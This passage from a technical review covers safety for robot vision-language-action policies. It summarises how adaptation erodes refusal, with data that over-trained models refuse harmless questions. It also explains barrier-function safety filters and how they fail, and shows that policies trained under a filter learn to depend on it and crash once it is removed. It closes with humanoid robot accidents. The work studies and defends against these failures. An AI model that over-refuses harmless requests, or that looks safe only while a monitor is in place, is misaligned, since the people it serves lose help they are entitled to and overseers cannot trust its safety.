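Zero movement is also less simple to teach than it sounds, because a VLA's outputs are on a normalised scale. If an arm command in the training data ranges from −0.4 to 0.8 and the network's scale runs from −1 to 1, the output for no movement is

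2 × (0 + 0.4)/(0.8 + 0.4) − 1 = −0.33

A later adaptation can break this. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the policy for a new robot whose commands range from −0.6 to 0.6, and recalculates the scale. If the policy still outputs its old stop signal of −0.33, the new scale converts it to a command of −0.2, and the arm moves. Yadav and colleagues avoided this kind of mismatch by keeping the scale from pretraining.

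SAFI works only where holding still is safe. Liu and colleagues chose tasks in which a scripted hold prevented both completion and accidents, and they acknowledge that an unstable object may need a controlled movement instead. Similarly, a gripper that has closed on someone's sleeve should let go. In one difficult task, where the robot moved a bowl that had stood between a plate and a small dish, 27.5% of the midway handovers still ended with the bowl on the plate. All results come from simulation and a single training run per policy. The stopping behavior is learned and stored in the policy's weights, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether it survives another round of fine-tuning.

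### Refusing a dangerous instruction

Refusing harmful instructions and avoiding unsafe contact need separate tests, because a robot can carry out a harmful instruction without touching anything it shouldn't, and it can knock over a glass during a harmless task. Many VLAs are built from language models that developers trained to refuse harmful requests, but each stage of further training can make the model less likely to refuse.

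The best-documented loss of safety occurs before a robot is involved. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2 Chat, a 2023 language model, to understand images, after removing unsafe text and pictures from the training data. The share of harmful text requests that the model answered still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, while its other language abilities hardly changed. The model answered 96.2% of harmful requests that included images.

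Extra safety training afterwards cut harmful answers to below 1%, but the model then refused 73.2% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Lee and colleagues recommend merging the weights of a safe model with those of a capable one, much as Yadav and colleagues do for robot skills.

Unlike these models, which could answer in words, a typical VLA outputs only movements, so it has no direct way to decline. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that VLAs may act even when the instruction is meaningless. A VLA could refuse by holding still, as in SAFI, but a developer has to specify the forbidden task in advance.

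*LIBERO-Safety* includes a more recent refusal test for models that reason about robot tasks but do not move the arm. Each model receives a picture of the scene and an instruction, and judges whether the action is safe. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly harmful instructions, 40% of those that ignored basic physics and 20% of those whose danger depended on the surroundings. For RynnBrain-CoP, the rates were 56%, 72% and 36%. Cui and colleagues tested both models as released, so these rates don't measure how much refusal either had lost in training. Both models most often missed dangers that depend on the surroundings, which a list of forbidden instructions is also least likely to cover.

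## Safety filters placed between the policy and the motors

Fine-tuning changes a policy's weights but normally doesn't change a separate safety filter, or shield. Shields for reinforcement learning go back to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). A developer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the door never opens while the lift is moving". An algorithm turns the rule into a component that blocks forbidden actions, regardless of how the policy learned to choose them. The shield needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states, a requirement the paper describes as unavoidable. Tools for building shields are still scarce. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names TEMPEST as the only known tool for environments with random outcomes, and extends a library of grid worlds to work with it.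 Robot arms move continuously, so filters for them more often use control barrier functions.

### The barrier condition

A control barrier function h(x) is a safety margin. It is positive when the robot's state x is safe, zero at the boundary and negative in a violation. The filter enforces

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a rate chosen by the developer. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. Among all commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal.

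Suppose a gripper tip is 0.25 metres from an obstacle and has to stay at least 0.05 metres away. The safety margin h is then 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 metres. With α at 2 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 2 × 0.20 = 0.40 metres per second, which is the tip's speed limit towards the obstacle. At a distance of 0.15 metres the limit is 0.20 metres per second, and at 0.05 metres it is zero. A robot that starts in the safe region therefore never leaves it, which engineers call forward invariance.

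If the policy proposes 0.60 metres per second towards the obstacle and 0.30 sideways, the filter returns 0.40 and 0.30. The sideways part doesn't reduce the margin, so it stays as it was. For a single constraint, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the correction as a formula:

v_safe = v + (b − a·v) a / |a|², whenever a·v < b

Here v is the proposed velocity, a is the direction in which h grows fastest, and b = −αh. In the example, a = (−1, 0), b = −0.40 and a·v = −0.60, so the formula reduces the forward speed by 0.20.

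The choice of α also sets how hard the robot must brake. A tip moving at the speed limit must decelerate at α²h, which is 0.8 metres per second squared in the example. With α at 10, the limit would be 2 metres per second and the required deceleration 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity. The guarantee assumes that the arm can brake this hard. A heavier payload can make that assumption false even if the policy and the filter stay the same.

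### The same filter with a longer gripper

Now suppose a developer fits a gripper that is 0.08 metres longer and fine-tunes the policy for it, but leaves the old length in the filter. The real tip starts 0.17 metres from the obstacle, so its margin is 0.12 metres. Its speed limit should be 0.24 metres per second, but the filter still calculates a limit of 0.40 metres per second.

If the policy keeps pushing forward, the filter stops the old tip position 0.05 metres from the obstacle. By then the real gripper would be 0.03 metres into it. The gripper makes contact when the old tip position is 0.08 metres away, where the filter still allows 0.06 metres per second. That is a gentle touch, but the filter keeps allowing forward motion after contact, and how hard the gripper presses depends on the arm's motors and the obstacle's stiffness. With α at 10, the gripper could hit the obstacle at 0.30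 metres per second.

The mathematics is still correct, but it applies to a gripper that is no longer on the robot. The calculated h stays positive throughout, so the filter's own record would show no violation and any test that relied on h would pass.

This failure is easier to fix than the loss of a safe behavior from a policy's weights. Someone has to remember to enter the new gripper length, but doing so restores the correct speed limit immediately, without training. The same error can occur without a new gripper, because picking up a long spoon also extends the robot's reach.

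### VLSA and its benchmark

*VLSA* applies this kind of filter, named AEGIS, to an unchanged VLA. Before the arm moves, a vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector locates the object, depth cameras capture points on its surface, and the software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses those points. In simulation, an ellipsoid with semi-axes of 6, 12 and 11 centimetres represents the gripper. The margin h is the distance between the two ellipsoids. Calculating the correction takes about a third of a millisecond.

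*VLSA* also introduced the SafeLIBERO benchmark, which has 50 episodes for each task and obstacle placement, or 1,600 in all. π0.5 hit the obstacle in 82.9% of episodes without the filter and 31.1% with it. Task success, counting episodes with collisions, rose from 57.8% to 67.5%. Avoiding obstacles can help with the task, because an object the arm knocks over may hide the target. But on the suite of long tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

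The averages combine widely different results. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists results for individual tasks. In one suite, AEGIS avoided the obstacle in every episode of some scenarios but in only 32% of episodes in another.

*VLSA* proves that the gripper cannot collide if the system has identified the obstacle correctly and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. It attributes the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors. The model may name the wrong object, or the detector may misplace it. To remove stray measurements, the software discards the fifth of the points farthest from the centre, which can cut off part of a real obstacle. The filter also covers only the gripper, so the forearm can hit something that the gripper has avoided.

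Better perception at the start of an episode would probably not prevent all the collisions. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a similar filter and gave it the obstacle's exact outline from the simulator at the start of each episode. The robot still collided in 18% of episodes with the obstacle near the target and 24% with the obstacle on the path. This filter also modelled only the gripper, which may explain some of the collisions.

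*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends AEGIS to more of the arm, using five ellipsoids to cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. The elbow and upper arm remain unprotected. In tests on a small physical arm, the SO-101, it touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

### KNOWS: finding the target in the policy's attention

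AEGIS uses a vision-language model to identify the obstacle. The model is too slow to run at every control step, so AEGIS runs it once and assumes the obstacle doesn't move. KNOWS, a filter by Park and colleagues, updates the scene continuously. It treats every movable object as an obstacle except the one the robot is meant to handle, which it identifies from the VLA's internals.

Most VLAs use a transformer, a type of network with many attention heads, each of which weights some parts of the image more than others. In π0.5, one head mostly gives high weight to the object that the arm is about to approach. KNOWS adds up this weight over recent steps for each object, divides by the object's size in the image, and exempts the object with the highest score. If no object scores clearly higher than the others, it exempts none. A separate network tracks where all the objects are.

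Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. The table gives averages over its four suites. "Fixed outline" is their filter with exact information at the start and no updates. "Safe success" means completing the task without a collision.

| Obstacle | Measure | No filter | Fixed outline | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the target | Collisions | 87.6% | 17.8% | 23.6% |
| | Safe success | 11.5% | 63.1% | 59.9% |
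| On the path | Collisions | 77.0% | 23.9% | 31.3% |
| | Safe success | 20.0% | 55.6% | 53.8% |
| Moving | Collisions | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |
| | Safe success | 21.4% | 25.5% | 55.8% |

KNOWS does slightly worse than the fixed outline when nothing moves, as expected, since the fixed outline is based on perfect information. Once the obstacle moves, the fixed outline is nearly useless because the filter keeps the gripper away from where the obstacle used to be.

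Park and colleagues keep the VLA frozen. They chose the head by running four episodes and measuring which head best followed the target. Fine-tuning could change what that head responds to, and KNOWS might then exempt a glass instead of the cup beside it. Unlike most filters, this one can fail because the policy's weights change. Repeating the four-episode test after fine-tuning would be a quick precaution, but it would not help if the policy reached for the wrong object, because the head follows whatever object the arm approaches, even if the instruction names a different one.

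### VLA-Stem: a learned layer over a frozen VLA

A filter that makes the smallest correction at each step can still cause the task to fail. The correction moves the robot off the path for which the VLA generated its next few actions, and a small sideways push just before a grasp may be enough to make the fingers miss.

*VLA-Stem* replaces the calculated correction with a second network of about 4.6 million parameters. The frozen VLA proposes eight actions, which the software converts into a short path. The second network receives this path, the robot's joint positions, and the location and size of up to three obstacles, and generates every action itself. It was trained with PPO in simulation, first to follow paths in empty scenes, then to avoid fixed obstacles, and finally to avoid moving ones. Its reward depends on the robot's distance from the path, not on keeping to a schedule, so the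 robot can wait for an obstacle to pass.

The tests covered three simulated tasks, each with fixed and with moving obstacles. Both versions of VLSA in the table received exact obstacle positions at every step.

| Method | Average collisions | Average collision-free success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 74.2% | 6.1% |
| π0.5 fine-tuned on avoidance demonstrations | 46.0% | 17.1% |
| VLSA, gripper only | 28.6% | 23.7% |
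| VLSA, gripper and arm links | 26.3% | 23.3% |
| VLA-Stem | 20.9% | 52.8% |

VLA-Stem avoids collisions modestly better than VLSA, but it completes more than twice as many tasks safely. *VLA-Stem* attributes VLSA's failures largely to disturbed grasps, and notes that VLSA's collision rate with moving obstacles is low partly because some episodes failed before the robot reached the obstacle.

The VLSA results also show how far a filter can fall short of its proven guarantee, even with exact positions. The team approximated box-shaped obstacles with ellipsoids. An ellipsoid has to be about 1.7 times as wide as a cube to enclose its corners, but the team chose the scale that gave the most collision-free successes, which may not have enclosed the box. A larger ellipsoid might have prevented more collisions but also blocked more grasps.

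Fine-tuning the VLA itself on avoidance demonstrations worked poorly. Performance peaked at 1,500 demonstrations and was worse with 2,000. The fine-tuned policies often failed to grasp irregular objects such as a carrot, which the original policy could often pick up.

VLA-Stem lowered collision rates from 73–100% to 20–40% and raised success rates from 0–20% to 47–60% on a real UR7e arm, with 15 trials per task and setting. The obstacles carried printed markers that a camera could locate precisely, so these trials provide little evidence of how well it works around ordinary clutter.

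Like the policies in earlier sections, VLA-Stem stores its avoidance behaviour in network weights, and it has no formal guarantee. It also has no input for the gripper's length. If the gripper changes, a developer can correct VLSA by measuring the new gripper, but would probably have to retrain VLA-Stem, which originally took about 82 million simulated steps to train.

### What a guarantee needs from the cameras

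| System | What perception must supply | Status of the safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| VLSA | The right obstacle and its full outline, once | Proof for the gripper if both ellipsoids enclose their objects |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | One hazard's outline once, then its position every five steps | Proof for a fixed hazard, exact measurements and continuous control |
| KNOWS | Every object's outline once, then all positions and the target at every step | A "practical safety margin", tested by counting collisions |
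| VLA-Stem | Position and size of up to three obstacles at every step | Counted collisions only |

Agarwal and Raghunathan explicitly distinguish the conditions their proof assumes from those the robot faces. The cameras only estimate the hazard's shape, the arm holds each command for a whole control step, and the hazard moves between updates. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore treat the fall in collisions with moving hazards, from 65.6% to 27.3% in simulation, as an empirical result rather than one the proof guarantees.

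A measured rate applies only to conditions like those of the test. A proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, so it is more useful after an adaptation, when a developer can check which assumptions the new gripper, camera or payload has broken. Some assumptions are much harder to check than others. A developer can measure whether an ellipsoid encloses the gripper, but can hardly verify that a vision model will always identify the right obstacle.

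### Does the policy learn safe actions or learn to rely on correction?

If a filter runs during reinforcement learning, the policy can become good at the task while proposing actions that would cause a crash without the filter. In the earlier example, the policy proposes 0.60 metres per second and the filter limits the robot to 0.40. A proposal of 0.90 would have produced the same movement and reward, so training does not teach the policy to propose lower speeds.

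Yang and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that had to reach a goal among obstacles. They trained it with and without a filter, and with and without a penalty for proposed actions that needed correcting. The table gives success rates in 1,000 random scenes, where hitting anything counts as failure.

| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |
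| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only a filter looked almost perfect until they removed the filter. It then did worse than a policy whose training had included neither safety measure. Adding the penalty solved most of the problem. For the proposal of 0.60, the penalty before weighting is

min(a·v − b, 0) + exp(−|v − v_safe|²/σ²) − 1 = −0.20 + 0.85 − 1 = −0.35

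with σ at 0.5. It is zero for any proposal that the filter leaves alone.

The penalty alone did nearly as well as the combination, 91.9% against 92.7%, so the penalty accounts for almost all the safety that remained in this test. The filter mainly prevented violations during training. With random disturbances to the motion, the combination had a clearer lead, 91.7% against 87.6%.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, ran a similar comparison on a simulated drone. The drone had to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted area, so following it exactly would break the constraint. Their filter predicts the next 20 steps and checks that a safe continuation exists. They multiplied the squared size of each correction by a weight and subtracted the result from the reward. The highest possible score was 250.

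| Penalty weight | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The penalty weight that gave the best score with the filter left the drone almost unable to fly the path without it. Every trained policy violated the constraints once the filter was removed, though higher penalties led to fewer violations. At a weight of 10, removing the filter made no difference to the average score, so a developer who compared only scores would have missed the violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing the filter even after training with a penalty.

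Yang and colleagues, who are more optimistic, ran a Unitree G1 humanoid without a filter. It walked around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high. They show individual runs but don't report a violation rate. *HULK* (2026), which trains another humanoid in much the same way, states that the policy does not inherit the filter's guarantee once the filter is removed. Any safe behaviour that remains is in the policy's weights, and further fine-tuning could erode it.

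*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed with a suitable filter can still reach the best performance that the constraint allows. Adding a filter only after training works less well, and on the drone it lowered an ordinary policy's score from 222.1 to 200.2. The filter may also have to correct such a policy repeatedly at the limit, which makes the movement jerky.

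None of these experiments involves a VLA. AEGIS, KNOWS and VLA-Stem all leave the VLA frozen, so it can't learn to depend on the filter, but it also was never trained to work with one. *VLSA* reports that the filter's corrections sometimes lifted the arm higher than in most of the training data, after which the policy behaved erratically and failed to return to its goal.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary fine-tuning to prepare a policy for a safety filter that pushes the arm off its usual route. A person demonstrates the task along curved paths and paths shifted to the left or right, rather than repeating the same direct movement. This requires no extra demonstrations and no obstacles in the scene. The training data is then more likely to include positions similar to those the filter pushes the arm into. On a real Franka arm with the filter running,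 this raised safe success from 0% to as much as 90%. The robot still needs the filter, because the varied demonstrations teach the policy to finish the task from more places but not to avoid obstacles.

### Logging both actions

The separate logs of proposed and executed actions that Zhou and colleagues ask for would also show how much the robot depends on the filter. If the filter corrected 1% of commands before fine-tuning and corrects 20% afterwards, the robot depends on it far more, and an error in the filter would do more harm. Running the adapted policy in a simulator without the filter would show the extent of that harm.

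During training, PPO has to store the action the policy proposed, but an algorithm that can learn from another controller's behaviour may store the filter's corrected action and treat the filter as an expert. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) records both actions at every step and trains a network to produce the corrected one from camera images and the robot's speed. Its data include states reached with and without the filter, since either set alone would leave gaps.

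The same choice arises when a person records demonstrations by steering a robot whose commands pass through a safety filter. A policy trained to imitate the person's commands will also copy the ones that needed correcting. Training on the executed actions instead teaches it the corrections, though it may not reproduce them in new situations.

Even a complete log of commands would not reveal the longer gripper, because the filter would appear to work as designed, correcting a proposed 0.60 metres per second to 0.40 with a positive margin. To find the error, a developer would also need to record a measurement that does not depend on the filter's model, such as contact force or motor current.

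### Contact, delay and cases with no safe action

All of these VLA filters keep the robot away from objects, which makes them unsuitable for tasks that require touching the hazard. Agarwal and Raghunathan limit their method to objects that the robot should leave alone, and *VLA-Stem* leaves contact and force to future work. In principle a barrier function can limit force. Let h be the maximum force minus the current force. If the surface has stiffness k, pressing at speed v raises the force by kv per second, so the condition becomes

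v ≤ α(F_max − F)/k

With a force limit of 20 newtons, a current force of 10 newtons, α at 2 and a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the filter lets the robot press forward at up to 2 millimetres per second. If the filter is set for a soft surface of 1,000 newtons per metre, it allows 20 millimetres per second. On the real surface, the force would then rise by 10 newtons in one 50-millisecond step and reach the limit by the next check. A filter for wiping or polishing would need an accurate stiffness value for each surface, which cameras do not measure.

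A safety filter does not protect objects that its perception system misses. AEGIS models only one obstacle, so it does not account for a second glass behind the first. KNOWS covers more objects, but only those its segmentation network recognises as movable.

Delay also weakens the guarantee. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter updates the hazard's position every quarter of a second. Their simulated hazards move at 5 centimetres per second, so they cover just over a centimetre between updates, but a hand moving at one metre per second would cover 25 centimetres. KNOWS updates at every step. On a workstation with two large graphics processors, this takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available, and a robot's onboard computer could easily be slower. Cui and colleagues add that a simulated benchmark cannot fully capture hardware latency or unpredictable human behaviour.

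The filter needs the obstacle's speed as well as its up-to-date position. In the first example, the condition allowed the gap to close at up to 0.40 metres per second. If a hand approaches at 0.50 m/s, the robot has to retreat at 0.10 m/s or faster to meet the condition. A filter that treats the hand as stationary would let the robot advance at 0.40 m/s, and the gap would close at 0.90 m/s.

If the hand approaches at 1 metre per second, the robot has to retreat at 0.60 metres per second. An arm that can manage only 0.25, or has a wall behind it, has no command that satisfies the condition. In that case, KNOWS commands an emergency stop. Agarwal and Raghunathan's current implementation carries out the policy's original action and records that it did so, so the filter gives no protection in some of the most dangerous moments. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let their filter violate the constraint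 slightly, with a penalty, so that it can always return a command.

Stopping is usually the best of these choices for an arm on a table, but it is not always safe. A walking robot that stops mid-stride will fall, which is why SLowRL used a recovery policy, and an arm that stops while pressing on someone's hand keeps pressing. The stop command also passes through the same computer and software as the filter, so it fails when they do unless separate safety-rated hardware can stop the robot.

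## Reported accidents with learned robot controllers

In 2025 and 2026, humanoid robots struck spectators at public shows, an engineer during a test and a padded wall on a practice track. A safety engineer also sued one manufacturer, alleging that it had ignored serious dangers. The published accounts have too little detail to show whether adaptation harms people outside the laboratory. None of them attributes an accident to fine-tuning or a software update, and most leave it unclear whether a learned policy was controlling the robot.

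### Spectators within reach

On 1 June 2026, a robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a Children's Day show at a botanical garden in Urumqi, China. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026) identifies the robot as a Unitree G1, a humanoid weighing over 30 kilograms. According to the organisers, the boy had no serious injuries and did not need to stay in hospital.

Accounts differ on who or what controlled the robot. Kowal describes a pre-programmed routine of kung-fu movements. The Russian state outlet RT en Español reports in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) that the boy's parents allege staff were operating the robot and offered no help afterwards. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* treats the kick as a question of liability for autonomous robots.

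These accounts could all be partly right. A staff member might start a stored routine by remote control while a learned policy computes the motor commands that keep the robot upright. If that policy receives only joint angles and balance readings, it has no information about a child standing nearby. It would therefore never have learned to avoid people, and fine-tuning could not have erased that behavior.

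The lack of separation is easier to establish. The kick is *Incident 1536* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. The entry describes martial-arts movements near children without clear barriers. A barrier a few metres from the robot would probably have prevented the kick, whichever account of the controller is correct. Neither Kowal nor RT en Español gives an explanation from Unitree or mentions retraining.

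A similar accident had happened in March, when a humanoid dancing in a shopping mall in Shaanxi hit a child in the face with its arm and carried on with the routine. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) attributes this to inadequate safety measures and an AI malfunction. The entry comes from the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. An AI system writes the monitor's summaries, which do not represent the OECD's official views. "Malfunction" may be the wrong word if the robot was never equipped to detect people. The entry also mentions experts who want collision avoidance to be mandatory for robots in public places.

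Earlier in 2026, a humanoid robot hit and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026). The summary attributes the collision to an unspecified malfunction.

In February 2025, a Unitree H1 lunged at someone who had held out a hand to it at a festival in Tianjin. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) attributes this to "a programming or sensor error". This leaves open whether a software change was responsible, since a programming error could include a faulty update, but a sensor error could occur without any recent change to the software.

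A robot can also hurt someone when its controller is working correctly. In December 2025, a Unitree G1 kicked an engineer, causing him pain, during a test in which it copied a person's movements in real time. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) presents the kick as an example of the risk of malfunction. The controller was at fault if it kicked without a kick to copy, but if the person had just kicked, it worked correctly and the mistake was letting someone stand within reach. It is unclear from the summary which of these happened, and there is no mention of a recent change to the robot's software.

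### Runners that did not stop

In August 2026, teams practised in Beijing for the World Humanoid Robot Games. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, describes a video of a robot that crossed the finish line at top speed and ran into a padded wall. The robot staggered backwards and fell, and sparks flew from its hip. Landymore's outlet, Futurism, could not independently verify the video, although footage from several angles suggests that it is authentic. The person who posted the video wrote that the robot had been running too fast to brake. Landymore does not name the robot's maker or report an explanation from the team.

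In another video from the practice runs, a new Unitree robot called "Superman" also failed to slow down after the finish. It hit an electrical box against a wall and fell over. Landymore mentions no injuries in either crash. The padded wall stopped the first robot after its controller failed to.

A running robot's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, as does the stopping angle of a robot arm's joint. With a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 5 metres per second stops in about 3 metres. At 10 metres per second, close to the average speed of a world-record 100-metre sprint, it needs 12.5 metres. Making a robot faster could therefore cause a crash on the same track, even if the robot brakes as well as before.

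Video of these crashes may not show whether the robots had learned to run faster from a reward that ignored stopping, since a late stop signal, a slipping foot or a badly chosen track could look the same. Landymore also reports a new rule that robots must complete their runs autonomously. Some teams may have needed new controllers to comply, but Landymore does not name the rule as a cause of either crash. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) attributes these and other failures only to unspecified technical faults.

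On 22 October 2026, Unitree's H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at a demonstration in Hangzhou, one day after the company unveiled the robot. A promotional video had shown it flipping after jumping from a platform about 4 metres high. Unitree did not reply to questions, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Because the H2-X's body is new, Unitree may have adapted its policy from an older robot, and that policy may not have suited the H2-X. No published evidence supports this, and a weak part could also have broken under a policy that worked well.

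### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The most detailed account of danger from a humanoid robot comes from a lawsuit that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the US company Figure AI, filed on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). Gruendel alleges that the company dismissed him days after he warned its executives about the robots.

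According to the complaint, a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the stainless-steel door. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* also describes impact tests on the Figure 02 robot. Gruendel says the tests measured impacts twenty times above the threshold of pain, and he estimates that the robot could produce more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. These tests concern what the hardware can do. One version of a policy may use only a small part of that force, but the next could use much more unless something outside the policy limits it.

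The blog article *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* gives further allegations from the complaint. A robot allegedly came within two feet of kicking someone in the head, and employees stood close to the machines without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops. An engineer allegedly had a physical safety feature removed because he disliked how it looked. If these claims are true, little besides the controller's safe operation protected employees.

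Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. According to the complaint, the company told him he was dismissed because of a change in business direction, weeks after it gave him a raise and a positive review. The dispute over why he was dismissed is not evidence about how the robots behaved.

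Even a verdict for Gruendel might not establish that the robots were dangerous. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the law firm DDG, explains that one of the California laws in the case protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. Another presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint, though the employer can rebut that presumption. A court might therefore not have to decide why a robot hit a refrigerator to find that Figure punished Gruendel for speaking up.

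Of these cases, this one comes closest to involving a change of task. Gruendel says he became more worried when Figure turned from factories to homes, because the robots could not reliably sense people nearby and had not completed the certifications needed for fully autonomous work. But his concern was about a planned use, and no published account reports that the punch or the near-kick followed training for household tasks. Figure's robots use a VLA called Helix, but the accounts do not establish whether it was running at the time.

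### What incident records contain

Workplace safety agencies investigate some robot accidents more thoroughly than journalists can. The Machine Record, a private register, collects such cases and links to the files of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Its entry *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 63-year-old worker who entered a robot cell in March 2018 to adjust a sensor. After the restart, the worker watched two complete cycles without incident, then stepped into one robot's area during the third. The robot moved down and fatally struck the worker's head.

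In February 2019, another employee went inside a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door. The robotic arm ruptured the employee's intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*. An interlock normally stops a machine when its door is open, so it does not protect a person who has shut the door from inside.

Both narratives describe what the worker was doing and how the injury happened, but neither identifies the type of controller or mentions whether anyone had recently changed its program. Either account could have read the same if a newly fine-tuned policy had controlled the arm.

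| Record | What the entries contain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Machine Record | Date, location if known, severity, narrative, stage of investigation, link to the official file | For these two cases, an OSHA document |
| AI Incident Database | Event number, likely robot model, setting, harm, short description | Public reports |
| OECD monitor | AI-generated summary, reason for classing the event as an incident or hazard | News coverage |

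The number of entries isn't a reliable count of accidents either, because an entry can cover several accidents or a lawsuit. One entry in the OECD monitor covers several crashes in Beijing, and another covers both the collision in Chengdu and a robot's fall on a stage in Shenzhen. A third, OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), is about Gruendel's allegations.

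The events in these collections are also not representative of all accidents. Spectators film a robot that falls over at a show, and a funny or frightening video spreads quickly, but an accident in which a warehouse robot bruises an employee may never make the news. Public humanoid demonstrations are therefore not necessarily the most dangerous use of learned controllers, even though they predominate in the collections.

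### How often does adaptation cause harm?

To find out whether recently adapted robots have more accidents, researchers would need to compare two rates:

rate ratio = (x₁/T₁) / (x₀/T₀)

Here x₁ is the number of accidents involving recently adapted policies and T₁ is the hours those policies were in use, while x₀ and T₀ are the same quantities for all other policies. A ratio of 1 means the two groups have accidents equally often.

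Suppose there were ten accidents, six of them with policies that developers had fine-tuned in the previous month. Whether this is evidence against fine-tuning depends on those policies' share of all operating hours. If their share was 60%, they had the same hourly accident rate as the other policies. If it was 10%, their rate was 13.5 times as high, and if it was 90%, about one sixth as high.

Public records do not even provide the numerators, x₁ and x₀, because an accident cannot be assigned to either without knowing which policy version was running. The version number alone would not identify the cause, since a robot may hit someone the day after an update for unrelated reasons. Investigators would have to run the old and new versions in a reconstruction of the same situation. If the collision happens with both versions, the new training probably did not cause the accident. If it happens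 only with the new one, the training history could help explain why, for example by showing that developers had dropped a cost term or collected data with a different gripper.

Published operating hours are just as scarce. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reports that 666 teams brought 2,056 robots to the Games in Beijing. Such counts are rare, but calculating a crash rate per run also requires the number of runs. If there had been five crashes, the rate would be one in 2,056 runs if each robot had made five practice runs, or one in 20,560 if each had made 50. The company Figure says that its robots worked at a BMW factory for 11 months and contributed to more than 30,000 cars, but neither number measures how often they came close to hurting someone.

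Near misses matter because serious accidents are too rare to reveal most changes in risk. Suppose a fleet has two accidents in the 20,000 hours before an update and four in the 20,000 hours after it. Even if the true rate had not changed, the newer version would have at least four of the six accidents about 34% of the time. If the fleet also recorded 50 near misses for every accident, it would have 100 before the update and 200 after it, a difference that chance could hardly explain. Near misses are an imperfect substitute for accidents, since an update might make collisions more forceful without making them more frequent, but developers could use them to detect a problem before anyone was hurt.

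Researchers can record every failure in simulation, as Daneshmand and colleagues did with their walking robot, but a company has to set up its own system to record failures. Gruendel's complaint alleges that Figure had no formal way to report incidents or track near misses. He created an anonymous survey for employees, but some brought their concerns directly to him instead.

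## Safety functions and approval outside the learned policy

Most of the robots that hit spectators had no barrier around them. Factories usually add protection that works whatever the controller does. Agility Robotics, a US company, has kept its humanoid Digit behind physical barriers at every customer site. In September 2026 it unveiled Digit 5, designed to work near people without barriers. According to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), a Chinese trade report, early access begins in the first half of 2027 and commercial sales at the end of that year.

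### How Digit 5 responds to people

*Built for the Real World* defines Agility Robotics' goal of "cooperative safety" as sharing a space with people at a safe distance without relying on barriers. The company's former product chief, quoted in Tech Briefs, contrasted this with collaborative safety, where a person and a robot can touch the same workpiece at once, so Agility is not presenting Digit 5 as safe to touch.

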